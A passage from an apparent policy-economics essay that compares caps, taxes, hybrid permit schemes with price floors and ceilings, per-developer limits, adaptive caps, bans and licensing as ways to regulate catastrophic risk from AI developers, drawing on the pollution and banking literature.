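| 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 92.7% |

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Trout and colleagues report that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, which suggests that a tax might help. But Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. Neither finding shows how much extra work it takes to make a more capable system safe.

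The result also comes from numerical simulations, not a proof. The model keeps the number of developers fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that some companies would give up, which may be the largest effect of a high tax. The same uncertainty applies to Trout's fee if it depends only on effective compute.

The government could also charge developers different prices for compute. In the model, a large enough subsidy for a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that developer can win easily and spend the rest of its subsidised compute on safety. This assumes that the prize doesn't depend on performance. If a better system is worth more even without a rival, the subsidised developer may keep improving its system. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

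If one developer expects a disaster to be worse than its rival does, subsidising the rival is often better than giving the same subsidy to the more careful developer. When the careful developer gets the subsidy, the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the added risk. With the subsidy, the rival has less need to cut corners, and the careful developer gives up less safety to compete.

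## Can a combined design do better than either instrument?

When a regulator misjudges costs, a cap holds the total fixed and a tax usually lets it move too far. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a mixture that lets the total move, but less than a tax would. The government issues tradable permits, charges firms a fee for each unit beyond their permits, and pays them a smaller amount for each permit they leave unused. No firm will buy a permit for more than the fee or sell one for less than the payment, so the fee is a ceiling on the permit price and the payment is a floor.

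In the original market, the marginal gain from q units is 30 − 2q, give or take 2, and marginal damage is 0.5q. Suppose the regulator issues 12 permits, with a price ceiling of 6.4 and a floor of 5.6. If the gain is high, permits would cost 8 under an ordinary cap. With the ceiling, firms instead pay a fee of 6.4 per unit for 0.8 extra units, which brings the total to 12.8. If the gain is low, the permit price would fall to 4 under an ordinary cap. With the floor, firms instead sell 0.8 permits back to the regulator at 5.6 each, which brings the total to 11.2. Both totals are the best possible, given the true costs.

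The match is perfect only because the example has two possible cost levels. If the gain were 1 higher than expected, firms would stop at 12.3 units, although the best total is 12.4. More steps would reduce such errors. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) explains that Roberts and Spence also described a version with many types of permit, in which the effective price rises in small steps along the marginal damage curve.

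Kennedy and colleagues see the main drawback of the simple version in choosing its three numbers. To find the best fee, payment and number of permits, the regulator generally has to know how firms' actual costs are distributed, which is what she was unsure about in the first place. But a rough choice can still be useful. Here are the losses in the original market and in the version with steep damage, compared with the best total in each:

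| | Marginal damage rises by 0.5 per unit | Marginal damage rises by 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Tax of 6 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| Cap of 12, floor of 5, ceiling of 7 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The mixture does not beat the better of the two simple instruments in either column. Its loss is slightly larger than the tax's in the first column and equal to the cap's in the second. But it avoids a large loss if the regulator is wrong about the slope.

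In Pizer's 1997 simulation of carbon policy, the best mix of permits and a price ceiling also did only slightly better than the best tax, which was the better of the two simple instruments. But when he set the cap at the 1990 level of emissions, which was far too strict in his model, selling extra permits at $100 per tonne of carbon gave much better results than a cap with no price ceiling.

### A ceiling can defeat the cap

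*A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) calls a price ceiling a safety valve because it protects firms from unexpectedly high costs. The name is misleading for a catastrophic risk, because the permit price reaches the ceiling when firms most want to expand, and the government then has to allow it.

Suppose again that a disaster does 100 of harm if the total exceeds 12 units. An ordinary cap of 12 prevents it. With a price ceiling of 7 on permits, firms expand to 12.5 units whenever the gain is high, which is half the time. The ceiling therefore adds an expected loss of 50 to save firms a small amount on permits.

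A ceiling of 8 would be safe in this market because the permit price never rises above 8, but for the same reason firms would never use it to buy extra permits. If the gain were 4 higher than expected, permits would be worth 10 each, and firms facing a ceiling of 8 would expand to 13 units. A ceiling set at the threshold is safe only if firms never use it. In AI, a discovery that made computing power far more valuable could push the permit price to the ceiling just as the race between developers became most intense.

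A price floor does not have this problem, since it can only reduce the total. With a cap of 12, a floor of 5.6 and no ceiling, the total is 12 when the gain is high and 11.2 when it is low. This design is better than the plain cap by 0.4 on average, and the total never crosses the threshold. A floor would also have kept the price of European carbon permits from falling as far as it did after the recession.

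A government that wants to give firms some relief could hold back part of the cap. With a cap of 12 permits, it might issue 11 and keep one in reserve to sell when the price gets high. The total still could not exceed 12, but once the government had sold the reserve, the price would rise as it does under any other cap, and firms would face the strict limit that the price ceiling was supposed to spare them.

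### A tax that follows the harm

Weitzman's comparison assumed a linear price, which charges the same rate for every unit. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that governments can use a nonlinear price instead. The rate can then differ from unit to unit, as income tax rates differ between brackets.

Suppose one firm creates all the units in the original market. The regulator can set the firm's bill equal to the total harm, which is 0.25q² for q units. The firm would pay 36 for 12 units and about 41 for 12.8. It then weighs its own gain against the full harm, so it chooses 12.8 units when the gain is high and 11.2 when it is low. The regulator can set this bill without knowing the firm's costs, though she would need information about them to choose the best cap or the best single rate.

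The bill can include a threshold. If exceeding 12 units triggers a disaster that does 100 of harm, the bill jumps by 100 above 12, and the firm stays at 12 even when its gain is high. It would exceed 12 only if its marginal gain were more than 22 higher than expected, and then the extra units would be worth more than the harm they did.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that a quantity limit is an extreme tax schedule, one that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount beyond it. The best tax schedule is therefore at least as good as the best limit.

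Kaplow and Shavell extend the argument to uncertain harm by charging the firm for the expected harm from its activity. The firm then minimises the sum of its control costs and the expected harm. A benevolent dictator who could see the firm's costs but was uncertain about the harm would minimise the same sum, so the firm makes the choice she would make. This assumes that costs and harm are unrelated. If they are related, the best schedule of charges changes, but Kaplow and Shavell say it still does better than a limit.

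The argument counters one of the earlier cases for a cap, in which the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 20 units and the disaster did 300 of harm. A cap of 5 did better than any single tax rate, but a schedule that added 20 to the charge for every unit after the fifth would also keep the firm at 5.

To write the schedule, the government must know the expected harm at every level of activity. Under severe uncertainty, there is no single expected harm to charge for. If one expert thinks the activity is 10,000 times as dangerous as another does, they will disagree about every rate in the schedule.

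The firm must also be able to pay. A bill that arrives after the firm has crossed the threshold does little to deter a firm that lacks the money to pay it, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument does not cover this case. The government could demand the money in advance, or use inspectors to stop the firm before it crossed the threshold, but then it would be enforcing a limit.

### When several firms share the harm

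With more than one source, the right rate for each depends on the total from all of them. Suppose firms A and B from the first example each face a schedule based only on their own units, with the rate equal to half the number of units the firm creates. A would create 6.7 units and B 8.6, for a total of 15.2 instead of 12. Firms could also reduce their bills by splitting up. A firm with 12 units would pay 36, but if it split into two firms with 6 units each, they would pay 18 in total.

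If the rate is instead half of the combined total, A creates 4 units and B creates 8, as under the tax of 6. But neither firm knows the rate until both have reported their units. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict it after a few rounds, much as they predict next week's prices for materials. This is plausible when many small firms produce a familiar pollutant. It is less plausible for a few AI developers with occasional large projects, because one project could change the rate for the other developers after they had committed their money. If the harm has a threshold, one wrong prediction could lead firms to cross it before they have learned to predict the rate.

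Numbered permits avoid the guessing because each has its own usage fee, equal to the marginal damage at its place in the sequence. In the original market, using permit 10 costs 5 and using permit 12 costs 6. If the gain is high, firms use 12.8 permits, and the last one has a fee of 6.4 and no resale value. Permit 10 sells for 1.4, which brings its full cost to 6.4 too. Every firm therefore pays the same for one more unit, and that price equals marginal damage at the total they reach. The government must issue more permits than firms could sensibly use, so that the total depends on the fees rather than the number of permits.

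Kennedy and colleagues observe that governments rarely if ever use such schemes, probably because they are complicated. Some places charge polluters in steps, with a higher rate above a certain level, as water and electricity companies often do. Kennedy and colleagues work out the best single rising schedule for all firms. It should be steeper when the regulator is less sure about costs across the industry, and flatter when she knows that firms differ a lot, because a steep schedule makes large firms cut units that smaller ones could cut more cheaply.

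### A price with a limit on each developer

The schemes described so far control the total, but sometimes the danger comes from one source getting too large. Suppose any source above 7 units becomes much more dangerous. A government can forbid every source from exceeding 7 units and use a tax or tradable permits below that level.

| | A's units | B's units | Total | Cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
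| Cap of 12 or tax of 6, no individual limit | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Cap of 12, limit of 7 per firm | 5 | 7 | 12 | 26 |
| Tax of 6, limit of 7 per firm | 4 | 7 | 11 | 31.5 |

Under the cap, A buys the permit that B can no longer use, so the total stays at 12. Under the tax, A has no reason to expand when B cuts back, so the total falls to 11. The limit costs firms more under the tax, but less harm remains. In both cases the price gives each firm a reason to stay below its limit, which a limit alone would not do.

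If the main danger is a single very capable model, the combination suits AI better than a simple tradable cap because no one can sell the right to exceed the limit. The regulator still has to know roughly where the danger begins and treat subsidiaries as one firm, or B could divide its 8 units between two companies.

Montero's (2005) *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions* gives some support for combining permits with fixed standards when the regulator cannot observe emissions, as in Santiago. Standards alone sometimes do better than permits alone in that case, but the best mixture is often permits alone and almost never standards alone. In his model, a government that already has standards would therefore nearly always gain by adding permits, though the model deals with ordinary air pollution rather than catastrophe.

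### Caps that change with the evidence

A simpler option is to start with an ordinary cap and revise it. If the gain is high in the original market, the 12 permits trade at 8 each while marginal damage is only 6. Kaplow and Shavell suggest issuing more permits until the price equals marginal damage, which happens here at 12.8 permits. The regulator still needs to know the marginal damage.

Weisbach thinks an expert agency could make such changes as quickly as a central bank changes interest rates. He argues that this would remove the difference between taxes and caps, but his argument depends on features of climate change. Energy systems change slowly, most clean technologies are public, and no single invention is likely to alter total costs much, so governments know almost as much as firms. He accepts that firms may know more when only a few of them cause the harm. AI is closer to that case,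 because a few developers keep their best methods secret and one discovery can change what a chip is worth.

Firms will also act differently if they expect a revision. Suppose a firm buys one of the 12 permits and leaves it unused. That leaves 11 for the other firms, so the price rises to 8, just as it would if the gain were high. A regulator who looked only at the price would issue more permits. She can avoid this by checking how many permits firms use.

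A tax that is adjusted to follow the evidence has a similar weakness. Suppose one firm creates all the units and pays a rate of 6 per unit this year, and next year's rate will equal marginal damage at this year's total. The best total is 12 in both years. But each unit the firm gives up this year lowers the rate on all of next year's units by 0.5. If it cares equally about both years, it will create 8.8 units this year and 12.8 next year, when the rate is only 4.4. If the threshold for disaster is 12, the second year's total would cross it. A hundred small firms would each have little reason to cut back this way because each would have almost no influence on the rate, but a dominant developer would have reason to do so.

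Firms also respond to revisions they cannot influence. If a developer expects the permit price to rise from $10 million to $40 million next year, it can save $1.5 billion by bringing forward a training run that needs 50 permits. A rush like this raises the current year's total under a tax, but under an annual cap it raises only the permit price. A cap loses this advantage if firms can borrow permits from future years. Weisbach warns that they might use those permits early and then press the government to issue more.

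This is a reason to start with a strict policy and relax it as evidence of safety arrives. Developers who expect permits to get cheaper have a reason to wait and to pay for research that might persuade the regulator to loosen the cap. That research may be biased, but waiting for a looser cap does less damage than rushing to beat a tighter one.

Weitzman thought that quantities might be better than prices in an emergency, when there is no time to find the right tax. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a government can announce a new tax rate as quickly as a new limit. That is true, but if a laboratory finds that its virus has started to spread, an order to stop has a predictable effect, while the effect of a higher tax depends on how much the next experiment is worth to the laboratory.

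### Banning the activity instead

Some people would forbid the most dangerous activities instead of using permits or taxes. Haldane (2010), then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, used Weitzman's reasoning in *The $100 Billion Question* to examine this option for banks after the financial crisis. He treated rules that make risky banks hold more capital as a kind of tax, and limits on what banks may do or how large they may grow as prohibition.

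A price high enough to cover the harm from the financial crisis would have ruined the banks. Haldane estimated that bailing out American banks cost taxpayers about $100 billion, but that the crisis lowered world output in 2009 by $4 trillion. If part of the damage lasted, the full cost was between $60 trillion and $200 trillion. He calculated that banks would have to pay more than $1.5 trillion a year to cover one such crisis every twenty years, while the world's largest banks were together worth only about $1.2 trillion.

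Haldane thought Weitzman's reasoning might favour limits over taxes. Studies suggested that banks stop becoming more efficient well before they reach $100 billion in assets, so limiting their size might sacrifice little efficiency. The 145 banks above that size had received more than 90% of government support in the crisis.

He also thought that simple prohibitions work better when nobody can calculate the risks. Gaps between blocks of dominoes stop a chain reaction whichever domino falls first, and limits on banks could contain a failure in the same way. A bank that knows exactly how much capital a rule requires can look for risks the rule doesn't quite cover. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from trading in securities, was 17 pages long, and the US had no major banking crisis for over half a century afterwards. The Basel II rules ran to thousands of pages,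 and the financial crisis overwhelmed them almost as soon as they took effect.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the US introduced deposit insurance at the same time as Glass-Steagall, and the insurance may explain much of the calm. Haldane's charts of about two dozen banks show almost no relationship between a bank's size and its losses. He called the evidence illustrative and said it was too early to draw policy conclusions.

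His use of Weitzman also isn't enough to justify a ban. Steep damage favours a limit on quantity, but that limit could be well above zero, and firms could trade permits under it. A complete ban is right only if even a small amount of the activity does more harm than good. In the original market, 12 units bring firms a gain of 216 and do 36 of harm, so a ban would leave society 180 worse off. It would make sense only if allowing the activity at all added more than 180 of expected harm, for example because the first unit might cause a catastrophe.

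Restrictions on American banks had other drawbacks. For decades, the law kept banks from opening branches in other states. More than 9,000 banks failed in the Great Depression, most of them with a single branch, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the lack of branches for the high failure rate. The restrictions also did not last. As business moved to foreign banks and investment funds, American banks persuaded Congress to lift the restrictions. The three largest US banks held 10% of the industry's assets in 1990 and 40% in 2007.

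A ban is simple to apply, but it leaves the regulator with little new information. She has no permit price to show what society is giving up, and no legal activity to study for ways to make it safer. If she guessed wrong about the danger, she might not find out. This lack of information is easier to accept for an experiment that adds little to medicine than for a general technology such as AI.

### How safe is safe enough for a licence?

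Licensing is a middle course. A regulator examines each project and allows only those that are safe enough. She can require a safety case, a structured argument from the developer, backed by evidence, that the project's risk is acceptably low. This lets her consider evidence that would be hard to turn into a tax rate, and she can refuse a project before it does harm.

But no safety case shows that the risk is zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. As with a cap, each refusal implies a minimum cost for the catastrophe. If the regulator refuses a system worth $1 billion to society because its risk is 2 in 100,000, her decision makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost at least $50 trillion.

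The regulator also has to decide what to do when there is too little evidence to show whether a system is safe. By the 3/n rule, confirming a risk below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, which nobody can run for most catastrophes. The decision can therefore depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on anything in the safety case, since the same lack of evidence leads to refusal if the law requires the developer to prove the system safe, but to approval if the regulator has to prove it dangerous.

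A standard for each project also does not limit total risk. If every licensed project has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 licences create a risk of about 1 in 100. To stay within a risk budget, the regulator has to tighten the standard as more developers apply, or limit the number of licences. If she limits the number, she has to allocate them by merit, lottery or auction. If she auctions them and lets developers resell them, she has created a tradable cap.
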